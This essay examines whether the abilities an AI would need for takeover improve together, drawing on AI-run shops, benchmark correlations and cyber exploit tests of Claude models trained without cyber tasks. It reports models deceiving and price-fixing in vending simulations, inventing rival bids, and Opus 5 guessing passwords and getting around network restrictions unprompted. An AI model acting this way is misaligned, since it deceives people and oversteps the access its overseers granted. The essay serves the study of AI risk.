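Real businesses have been harder for AI than simulated ones. In 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic says the model lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed the setup and upgraded the model. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that leading models were running the office vending machine at a profit by the end of the year.

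Andon Labs later opened a full shop in San Francisco. It gave Luna, an agent built on Claude models, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and told it to make a profit. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed about 20 applicants and arranged for rubbish collection and a security system. The shop opened in April 2026. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months the shop had taken in roughly $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left. Luna was charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25.

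Luna was kind to its staff but hardly managed them. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, so one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts before anyone acted. Andon Labs had to prompt Luna to look for its own policies and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended ending the person's employment, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. According to etailment, Andon Labs also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

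An agent running on Google's Gemini did no better with a café in Stockholm. In its first month or so, it took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the agent arranged permits, internet and suppliers, but also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late to get any on others. An Andon Labs employee blamed the ordering mistakes on the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, saying it forgot old orders once they fell outside that limit.

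In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models have to think of a business as well as run it. In one snapshot of the results, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were running 15 businesses. The businesses had made 12 sales in total, and all 15 were losing money.

These losses are weak evidence about how well AI can run a business, because many human-run businesses also lose money at first and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Rent for Luna's shop was $7,500 a month, so five months' rent would have been nearly twice the shop's revenue. The café had set-up costs, and the 15 businesses in the snapshot had lost only about $2,700 in total.

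The kind of mistakes the agents made matters more, because an AI that wanted to run a secret organisation for years would need to do the things they failed at. The agents handled a lot of routine administration, but they failed when they had to remember a policy, keep track of stock or notice that nobody was buying. Better records might fix much of this, though, and developers have a strong commercial reason to provide them.

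### Doing AI research

Of the abilities on the takeover lists, AI research is the one developers want most, because a model that speeds up their research helps them build the next model before their competitors do. It is also an especially dangerous ability to leave in, because it could help a system make up for the others it lacks.

Anthropic used to test whether a model could do serious AI research with a set of tasks that it should fail if it could not. Opus 5 now beats the highest human mark on all but two of them. One task is to speed up code that does heavy calculation. A 300-fold speedup corresponds to about 40 hours of human work, and Opus 5 achieved about 449-fold. It fell short on forecasting and on writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), where it passed 81% of the complex tests and the human mark was 90%. Because so many recent models pass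 the other tasks, Anthropic no longer relies on the set to show that a model is safe.

These tasks are well defined, unlike much research. Anthropic's staff used Opus 5 in their daily work and judged that it was nowhere near able to replace them, especially the senior ones. They found that AI helped mostly with engineering and much less with deciding what to investigate. In July 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its work meaningfully but had not yet doubled the pace of its progress for any sustained period. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and the company publishes only part of the data, for competitive reasons.

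In September, the outside evaluator METR (2026) spent ten business days testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a race to train a small language model within a limited budget and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the model's system card.

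That post also describes a much longer METR investigation inside Anthropic, published about six weeks later. METR estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

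Whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold depends on how much of the increase AI caused. If progress doubled and AI accounted for three-quarters of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.75 times as fast, short of the doubling that Anthropic uses as its test. If progress tripled, the same share would have made it 2.5 times as fast, well above the threshold. The estimate is too uncertain to settle the question, and Anthropic removed some of the most important findings from the public version, including the analysis of what might slow research down.

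Naam reads OpenAI's figures on its own work as evidence of slower change. He thinks the models are impressive but far less capable at real research tasks than forecasts of an approaching superintelligence assume. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. So the most optimistic and most pessimistic readings rely largely on data from different companies, and the data measure different things. A model can fail at most long research tasks and still save researchers a great deal of time on short ones.

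### What developers teach on purpose

Companies say little about their training tasks, so outsiders mostly guess from the products they sell. On that basis, long-range planning and the engineering side of AI research are the clearest cases of deliberate training. Both are central to the coding work that companies advertise, and programs can check much of the result, so training needs less human marking. Research judgement is harder to teach because nobody can assess it as quickly.

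Skill at running influence campaigns looks more like a by-product. Anthropic has no obvious reason to teach its models to discourage people from voting, yet the helpful-only models can do much of the work of such a campaign. This is presumably because the work uses skills that Anthropic has an obvious reason to teach, such as writing well, using software and adapting to setbacks. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the cyber skills that Opus 5 has despite its withheld training. Persuasion in conversation is harder to classify, since companies may reward it directly when they train a model to please customers.

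Developers can also discourage a model from using a skill it has learned. After earlier Claude models deceived others in the vending simulations, Anthropic adjusted Opus 4.8's training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still took part in price-fixing, though less than its predecessors. Andon Labs found no examples of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen before. The model also made less money. But two months later, Opus 5 invented rival bids and led the ranking. The training change therefore probably affected Opus 4.8's behaviour more than Claude models' abilities.

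Running an organisation remains the weakest of these abilities, despite the demand for it. Companies are already trying to sell AI managers, and they learn what to fix when a shop run by AI loses money. The ability may therefore improve even though a developer worried about takeover might prefer to leave it weak.

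## Do abilities rise together in general systems, or can they come apart?

Today's models write software far better than they run shops. If abilities keep improving at such different rates, a powerful system might always be bad at something a takeover would require. If abilities mostly improve together, a system that becomes excellent at ordinary work will probably become good at hacking and persuasion too, unless its developers find a way to prevent it.

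### The case for specialists

One sceptical argument compares AI to sport. The winner of an Olympic triathlon is rarely a champion swimmer, cyclist or runner, because triathletes divide their training between three sports and the best body for one is wrong for another. A relay team of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner would easily beat the best triathlete.

In AI, for example, ChatGPT often made illegal chess moves in 2023, while the chess program Stockfish could beat any human. Stockfish's developers wrote the rules of chess into its code, so it can't make an illegal move, and trained its neural network only to judge chess positions. ChatGPT was trained to predict text, and only a tiny part of that text was about chess. The easiest way to make a chatbot excellent at chess was to let Stockfish choose its moves.

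On this view, companies will build advanced AI as a set of specialist systems, with a manager program that assigns each job to the right one. The manager might not be very clever, just as the manager of a team of engineers doesn't have to be the best engineer. A specialist that turned against people would have few ways to harm them. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, could only output chess moves.

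This is less reassuring if the manager is the part that turns against people, because it can use every specialist under it. Companies have also not gone very far in this direction. Some sell specialised models for programming, but most of the leading models at least try to do everything, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

Another sceptical argument is that a single AI system is unlikely to be good enough at everything a world takeover requires. The sceptic assumes that the system would have to do better than 99.9% of workers, human or AI, in every relevant area, from strategic planning to engineering. People with higher IQs tend to do better at all sorts of tasks, but the chance of finding one person in the top 0.1% at all of them is tiny. The sceptic expects the same of AI systems, with a different specialist leading each field.

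### The case for general improvement

The usual reply is that AI systems improve more broadly than people do. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, except tasks that GPT-3 could already do perfectly and tasks that neither could do. An adult usually improves in one or two fields in a year, depending on what they practise.

The sceptic can answer that going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was more like growing from age 10 to 20. Children get better at everything as they grow up, but adults still specialise, and more advanced AI systems may too.

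Unlike a model, the triathlete and the adult each have only one body and a few decades to practise. A developer can give a model more weights, data and computing power, and train it on law and programming in the same month. These resources are still limited, so training on one subject can take some away from another. But they have grown enormously, and nobody knows of a point at which a model has to get worse at law to get better at programming.

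In one exchange on this question, the sceptic agreed that a single unspecialised AI might overtake even the most skilled human specialists, but still doubted whether it could also beat all the other AIs. This concession matters because a system that hacks better than any person has the ability to hack, even if a specialised AI hacks better still. The sceptic is then relying on other AI systems to stop it, rather than on any lack of ability.

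Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argue that abilities rise together. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, they discuss an idea they heard from senior people in AI, that a company could build an extremely persuasive AI and use it only to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI. The AI would only talk, so it would need no robots or laboratories.

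Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a system would need a very broad understanding of the world. Politicians would be wary of an AI known for convincing anyone of anything. To persuade them, it would have to predict how they might react to many things it could say, and steer them towards a conclusion they would normally resist. To predict people that well, it would have to be able to think any thought that people can. Its developers could not restrict that reasoning to predicting politicians, because they train an AI and do not design its parts. The AI could use the same reasoning to work out how to escape their control.

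They compare this to training an AI to drive red cars and being surprised when it also drives blue ones. The comparison is convincing because a car's colour doesn't affect how you drive it, but the two sides disagree about whether persuasion and hacking are that similar. They may be more like driving a car and flying a plane, which both require good judgement and quick reactions, but a driver still needs lessons to land a plane. If so, a persuasive AI would still have to learn to hack, though general reasoning might help it learn quickly.

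Yudkowsky and Soares also think narrow systems are less useful. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not change the economy, and people began to expect AI to do so only after ChatGPT. Companies therefore have a reason to keep building general systems. This argument does not show whether a general system could lack one particular skill.

### Why the chances can't simply be multiplied

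Suppose a takeover requires eight abilities, and a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being good enough at each. If these chances are independent, the chance that it is good enough at all eight is (1/1,000)⁸, or 10⁻²⁴. Even if people built a trillion such systems, the chance that any of them was good enough at all eight would be one in a trillion.

This calculation is valid only if having one ability makes a system no more likely to have another. If a general improvement in AI raised the chance of each ability from 10% to 90%, the chance of having all eight would rise from 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million, to 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The whole set would become about 43 million times as likely, even though each ability became only nine times as likely.

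The abilities are no longer independent when old and new systems are pooled. If half of all systems come from before the improvement and half from after it, each ability is present in half of the systems. Someone who knew only how common each ability was, and assumed independence, would estimate that 0.5⁸ of the systems, or about 0.4%, had all eight. The true figure would be about 21.5%, because nearly all the systems with every ability are new.

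Researchers have a simple way to describe abilities that go together, called the one-factor model:

score = loading × general factor + remainder

The general factor is a number for each AI model that roughly measures how capable it is overall. Each test has a loading, which measures how much its results depend on the general factor. The remainder is everything else that affects a model's score on that test, such as a particular strength or weakness, or luck.

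If researchers scale each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the general factor accounts for. Multiplying two tests' loadings then gives the correlation between them, as long as their remainders are unrelated. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 would therefore have a correlation of 0.64, and the general factor would account for 64% of the variation in each.

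We can use this to redo the calculation about the top 0.1%. If abilities follow a bell curve and every pair of the eight has a correlation of 0.5, which is about the average for human mental tests, the chance of being in the top 1 in 1,000 at all eight is roughly 1 in 6 million, so more than a thousand people alive today would qualify. The real number is probably lower, because each of these fields takes years of practice and people have to choose between them. But this limit comes from the length of a human life, so we shouldn't assume it applies to AI. With a correlation of 0.66, the chance rises to about 1 in 300,000.

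A takeover would also probably not require a system to be in the top 0.1% at everything.

### What the test scores show

Several studies have measured how closely models' abilities are correlated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) treated language models like people taking an intelligence test. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) aimed to predict how well future models would do on difficult tasks from their scores on simple tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether tests presented as measures of safety actually measure general ability.

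The first of these used factor analysis, which fits a version of the one-factor model. The others, and Epoch AI, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. Both methods show how much a single number can explain.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation one dimension explains |
|---|---|---|---|
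| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 pretrained models | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| Ren and colleagues, pretrained models | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Tests created since 2023 | About half |

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from the public website Hugging Face. Many were near copies of each other, so the researchers removed any that seemed too similar. Among the 591 that remained, scores on every test were positively correlated with scores on every other, and the average correlation was 0.73. In people, the average is 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

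Models may look more uniform than people partly because their tests were more alike. All 12 consisted of written questions about mathematics, general knowledge, reading and common sense. None involved spatial reasoning, which is a standard part of human intelligence tests. Many were also very long, which reduces the effect of luck and raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure.

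The tests provide little evidence about takeover abilities. Across models, scores on one test that mixed computer security, marketing, general facts and trivia had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on health questions. But only some of the test's questions were about computer security, and answering such questions is much easier than breaking into a network.

Ren and colleagues tested models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The correlation between models' results and their general capability scores was about 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The published figures have a minus sign because the researchers reversed the scoring so that a higher score meant a safer model.) Dangerous knowledge was also closely related to the amount of computing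 power used in training.

So developers who made their models better in general also tended to make them more knowledgeable about weapons and cyber attacks. These figures are the most direct evidence here that an ability relevant to takeover rises with the others, but they measure knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

Ruan and colleagues studied two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to act over many rounds instead of answering one question. Using only the results of weaker models, they worked out a formula that predicted a model's performance on these tasks from its scores on ordinary tests. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's performance, although GPT-4 was much better than any model used to make it.

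The programming test was especially important in both formulas. This suggests that a company that makes its model better at writing code will probably end up with a better agent, whether or not it wants one. The result doesn't show that programming skill itself makes models better agents, since the same companies may have worked on both. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, when agents were far weaker than they are now.

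Epoch AI has compared more recent models, up to Claude Opus 4.5. It ranked the models on each test and measured how well the rankings agreed. The median correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, we would expect a much bigger gap between those last two figures.

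Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older. Similarly, GPT-2 from 2019 would lose to Opus 4.5 on almost any test, even if the skills tested were unrelated. Epoch AI warns that correlations between tests will be higher for this reason when the models compared span a wide range of release dates. It also found that current models differ on METR's time horizons and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though scores on both correlate well with scores on other tests over the longer period.

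### Where abilities come apart

A single measure of general ability explains most of the variation between models, but not all of it. Ruan and colleagues needed three dimensions to explain about 97% of the variation. The first was general ability, the second was mathematical reasoning and coding, and the third was mainly programming. Programming may have stood out because their sample included models that developers had trained specifically on code.

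Epoch AI found a second dimension in newer tests. Models at one end were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models furthest towards that end were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the dimension "Claudiness". GPT-5 was at the other end. This fits the companies' apparent aims, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding.

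The Claude dimension was barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Most models had not taken most of the tests, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which could distort such a small effect. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so newer versions of Claude may have caught up in mathematics. But the pattern suggests that a company's choices can make a general model better at one kind of work without making it equally good at another.

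Epoch AI's general dimension also explains less of the variation than those in the other analyses. Its tests were more varied, and included video, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio. A collection of similar written tests tends to make abilities look more unified than they are. None of the collections properly covers persuasion, running organisations or long-term strategy, so it is hard to know how closely these abilities follow the general dimension.

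Some other qualities improve little or not at all as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy, so that a model 80% sure of its answers should be right 80% of the time. More capable models were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.2. They were also somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its refusals. These results show that general progress does not improve everything, although neither quality is an ability a developer would want to remove to prevent a takeover.

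People and models also have very different strengths. For years, most people found the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and did little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models did the opposite. It would make no sense to rank people and models on a single scale covering both kinds of test. Models' abilities may therefore rise together, but in a different pattern from ours. For example, a person who knew as much about chemistry as the best models could almost certainly run a shop, but a model with that knowledge might not be able to.

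Whether gaps appear by themselves depends mostly on how much of a test score general ability leaves unexplained. The average loading in Ilić and Gignac's analysis was 0.81. On a test with that loading, we would expect a model whose general ability is two standard deviations above average (roughly the top 2%) to score about 1.6 standard deviations above average. The unexplained part would typically move this up or down by about 0.6, so the chance of the model scoring below average is only about 0.3%. Across eight such tests, if the unexplained parts are unrelated, the chance of at least one below-average score is about 2%.

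So if takeover-relevant abilities behave like these tests, a very capable model will rarely be worse than average at one of them by accident. But the more practical abilities could have much lower loadings than the tests do. And being below average would not make a model safe if the average kept rising.

### What correlations can't show

All these analyses compare similarly trained models. Most learned from much the same public text, and most of their developers wanted them to be good at much the same things. The more money and computing power a developer had, the more its model learned about everything, including hacking. So abilities would correlate strongly even if each one depended on completely separate training.

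Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce almost the same test scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at every task, and all a developer can do is increase it. In the "contingent" world, a model's many abilities are unrelated and a developer has to work on each separately, but models still improve at everything because customers want them to and developers pay for the work.

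Abilities have risen together in some AI systems but not in others. DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at the board game Go and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained simply to predict text from the web started beating specialised programs at many different language tasks. The Claude dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI considers companies' current spending on specialised training data and practice tasks to be stronger evidence, since companies would have less reason to buy separate tasks for each industry if skills transferred easily. But companies might buy these tasks and then find that the skills transfer anyway.

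The truth could also lie between these extremes. General reasoning might be enough to make a model a nearly competent hacker, while expert hacking still required specific practice. A developer trying to prevent a takeover would then need to know whether a model could reach a dangerous level of hacking skill without that practice.

A strong correlation between abilities also doesn't rule out building a model that lacks one of them. If general ability and cyber ability had a correlation of 0.86 across 591 models, replacing one of the best models with one that was equally capable overall but terrible at hacking would lower the correlation by only about 0.01. The correlation could therefore be strong because hardly anyone had tried to leave an ability out.

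Ideally, a developer would test whether an ability can be left out by training two models in the same way, except that one gets no text or tasks related to the ability, and then having skilled testers try hard to draw the ability out of both. In the deep world, the two models would be about equally good at it, unless the missing training made one of them worse at everything. In the contingent world, the model without that training would be much worse at it and nearly as good at everything else. Few developers would pay to train a leading model twice, but Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, which allows a rougher comparison.

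## What happened when a developer left cyber tasks out of training?

In 2026, Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. It did so after Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, turned out to be extremely good at hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, largely because of its cyber skills.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They gave the model a program's source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file.

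The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight, and had a working exploit by morning.

A model can't memorise a flaw that nobody knows about, so these results are good evidence of real skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found Mythos Preview more capable than earlier models.

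Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They believed its skill at exploiting software flaws came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. The change was sudden. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

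Anthropic's statement that it did not set out to give Mythos Preview this level of cyber skill does not rule out that the model had some practice at cyber tasks. A company could include some security exercises among its coding tasks without meaning to produce an expert hacker.

### Holding the skill back

About a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber abilities while training the next model it released, Claude Opus 4.7, meaning to reduce them more than the model's other abilities. Anthropic did not say in the announcement what methods it had tried or how well they had worked.

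In later tests, Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at difficult software engineering, but Anthropic found that it produced a full Firefox exploit in only 1.2% of attempts, about the same rate as Opus 4.6. The experiment may have stopped cyber skill from rising with coding skill, but both models scored so close to zero that the exploit test could easily have missed a difference.

Opus 4.7 kept some ability to attack software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, tested Claude models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could steal from the contract called truebit.

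In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8, released in May, and Opus 5, released in July, on cyber tasks. Its wording in the Opus 5 system card is slightly more cautious: it did not "deliberately" train the model on such tasks, and any cyber skill "likely" came from general improvements.

Opus 5 could still learn hacking skills from its pretraining text and from the programming practice it presumably had. Anthropic gives only a general description of how it filtered that text.

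Besides leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, Anthropic added classifiers to block requests such as writing exploits. It turned these classifiers off for its main tests of the model's cyber ability, so the scores below reflect what the model could do without them rather than what the public could get from it.

### What the tests measured

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a full attack. Security researchers Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built it from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw. The test divides the attack into 16 abilities, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes, which is a complete exploit. Programs check each ability.

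In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model must find a flaw as well as exploit it. Anthropic built the test from 228 open-source projects, with about 830 starting points. The model is told where to feed data into a program but gets no hints about what might be wrong. It gets a small score for crashing the program with a memory error and the full score for taking control of what the program does next.

The Firefox 147 test focuses on exploitation. The model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 found in that version of the browser. It has to work out which ones an attacker could use, then build an exploit that copies a secret file. Each model makes 250 attempts, with some of the real browser's defences absent. Gaining partial control of the program earns half marks.

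CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack. The model has to choose between routes, recover from mistakes and deal with simulated employees and security monitoring. Anthropic used nine of the scenarios, which Irregular keeps private so that models can't learn them in training.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
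| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| ExploitBench: average abilities shown, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

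Anthropic also tested the models on ExploitGym, a collection of 869 real flaws in browsers, the Linux operating system and other software. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 and came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per flaw. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, which is a weakness of this test.

### How Opus 5 improved without cyber tasks

Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on every test in the table, although the two models came out only eight weeks apart and Anthropic says it left cyber tasks out of training for both. If that is true, some other part of the training made Opus 5 much better at hacking.

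General progress is the most obvious possible explanation. Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test, and nearly doubled its average on ExploitBench. We would expect this if finding and exploiting flaws depended heavily on everyday programming skills.

The rise from 2 complete exploits to 99 looks much more dramatic, partly because an exploit needs many things to go right. Each model made 410 attempts, trying each of the 41 flaws five times with encouragement to keep going and five times without. If a complete exploit took ten steps and a model were equally likely to succeed at each, Opus 4.8's results would mean that it got each step right about 59% of the time, compared with 87% for Opus 5 and 89% for Mythos 5. The number of steps is invented, but the example shows how a large improvement at each step can turn a model that almost never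 succeeds into one that succeeds about a quarter of the time.

Opus 5's training data may also have included more about hacking than Opus 4.8's. It ran to May 2026, after Anthropic had published detailed accounts of some of Mythos Preview's exploits. The software flaws used in ExploitBench are also public. So some of the improvement may have come from this material rather than from better reasoning and coding, even if Anthropic kept every cyber task out of post-training.

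Leaving cyber tasks out of training did not keep cyber skill low. Opus 4.8 never produced a complete exploit on OSS-Fuzz, which might have encouraged a developer hoping to limit cyber skill this way, but the next Opus model might then have disappointed them.

### Where Opus 5 still fell short

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but worse at turning them into working attacks. The gap was clearest in the Firefox test. Of the attempts that gained at least partial control of the program, Mythos 5 turned 98% into complete exploits, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

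On OSS-Fuzz, the difference between 4 and 13 complete exploits is less certain. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally likely to produce each of the 17 exploits, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 5% of the time. The two models were also fairly close on ExploitBench, as the imaginary ten-step exploit suggests.

A model could learn to find flaws without any cyber tasks and still struggle to exploit them, perhaps because ordinary programming gives more practice at finding flaws. A programmer often has to work out why a program crashes, but rarely has to arrange its memory so that the crash gives an attacker control. This difference in practice wouldn't explain the gap on CyScenarioBench, where much of the difficulty is in planning and adapting.

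The AI Security Institute judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, according to results that Anthropic published. The institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. A version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, but with so few attempts, the difference doesn't show that Opus 5 was better.

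Doing Life is a similar range with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had finished it. Opus 5 got to step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but on average it completed fewer steps than they did. The last range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both failed to finish it, but Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

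These results may fit with Anthropic's, because the ranges test somewhat different skills. The institute builds its networks with weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords. An attacker who can find and combine these weaknesses may not need to build a difficult new exploit. If so, Opus 5's weakness at exploitation would matter less in an attack on a badly protected company than the Firefox scores suggest.

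The institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once it was inside. It tested the model on small simulated networks that nobody was defending, and setting off alarms had no consequences. The results show that Opus 5 has some cyber ability, but not that it could break into a well-guarded AI company.

Opus 5 has also tried simple tricks of this kind without anyone asking it to. After a service accidentally logged out an unfinished version of the model, the model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found rare cases of Opus 5 trying to get around network restrictions to finish a user's task. The company does not consider these cases a significant risk, but they show that a model may use the cyber skills it has even when its job has nothing to do with hacking.

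### Did withholding the tasks cause the gap?

Opus 5's strength in other areas is the best evidence that withholding cyber tasks made a difference. Anthropic found the model comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many tests of ordinary work, and sometimes better. On CursorBench, a programming test, it scored within half a percent of Fable 5's best. If exploiting flaws depended only on general programming skill, we might expect Opus 5 to be nearly as good at that too.

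But nobody has compared Opus 5 with an otherwise identical model that was trained on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 differs from Opus 5 in other ways, and outsiders can't check most of them. *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The version sold as Fable 5 costs customers twice as much to use as Opus 5, which may mean that it is a larger model. A larger model could be better at difficult exploits even if both had the same training.

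Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 is simply better than Opus 5 at certain long, hard tasks. Anthropic also considers it stronger at long biology research projects, though the decision to withhold cyber tasks had nothing to do with biology. Opus 5 can therefore fall behind for reasons other than a lack of cyber training, and we don't know how much of the exploitation gap those reasons explain.

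Exploiting flaws is also generally harder for models than finding them. Before it released Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. If one model is somewhat weaker than another, we should expect the gap to be largest on the harder task. Opus 5's pattern of strengths would then be normal for a model at its stage and not a sign that training had left something out.

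Mythos Preview's results are another reason to doubt that withholding cyber training caused the gap. The model produced a full exploit in 70.8% of its attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5, and 12 complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, compared with 4. If Mythos Preview acquired these skills as a by-product of general progress, a model can beat Opus 5 at exploitation without targeted cyber training, and the next Opus model might do so even if Anthropic kept withholding cyber tasks.

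Alternatively, Mythos Preview's training may have included some cyber tasks even though Anthropic did not explicitly train it to hack. If so, withholding the tasks might explain more of Opus 5's shortfall, but Mythos Preview would be weaker evidence that such skill appears by itself. It is hard to use Mythos Preview as strong evidence for both claims without knowing what was in its training. We know even less about Mythos 5, since the statement by Carlini and colleagues was about Mythos Preview.

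Anthropic could settle much of this by taking two copies of the same pretrained model and training one with cyber tasks and the other without. It wouldn't have to train a leading model twice from the start. Comparing the copies would show what the tasks added, but not what the model had already learned about hacking from its pretraining text.

### How far to trust the scores

Most of the scores come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The company had reason to want Opus 5 to look weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking, since it was about to sell Opus 5 to the public. But it had little to gain from reporting that a model trained without cyber tasks had improved so much at them. So the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more believable than the exact size of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

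ExploitBench is easier to trust than Anthropic's private tests because outside researchers designed it and programs score it. For an earlier round of results, which included Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley the records of every attempt so they could check them. The AI Security Institute's tests are even more independent, but they covered an early version of Opus 5 and used only three simulated networks.

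The scores may also understate what Opus 5 can do. Anthropic built no special software to help the model on ExploitBench, and just telling it to keep trying when it stopped early raised its average from 9.62 abilities to 10.14. The AI Security Institute also thought the models it tested would probably have got further with a larger budget. A determined attacker, or a system with its own reasons to hack, might put more effort into an attack than these tests allowed.

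### What later models add

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which followed in September 2026, matched or beat Mythos 5 on the company's cyber tests and did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of them. These results show that the more powerful Mythos line kept improving, but again they don't show how much cyber training contributed.

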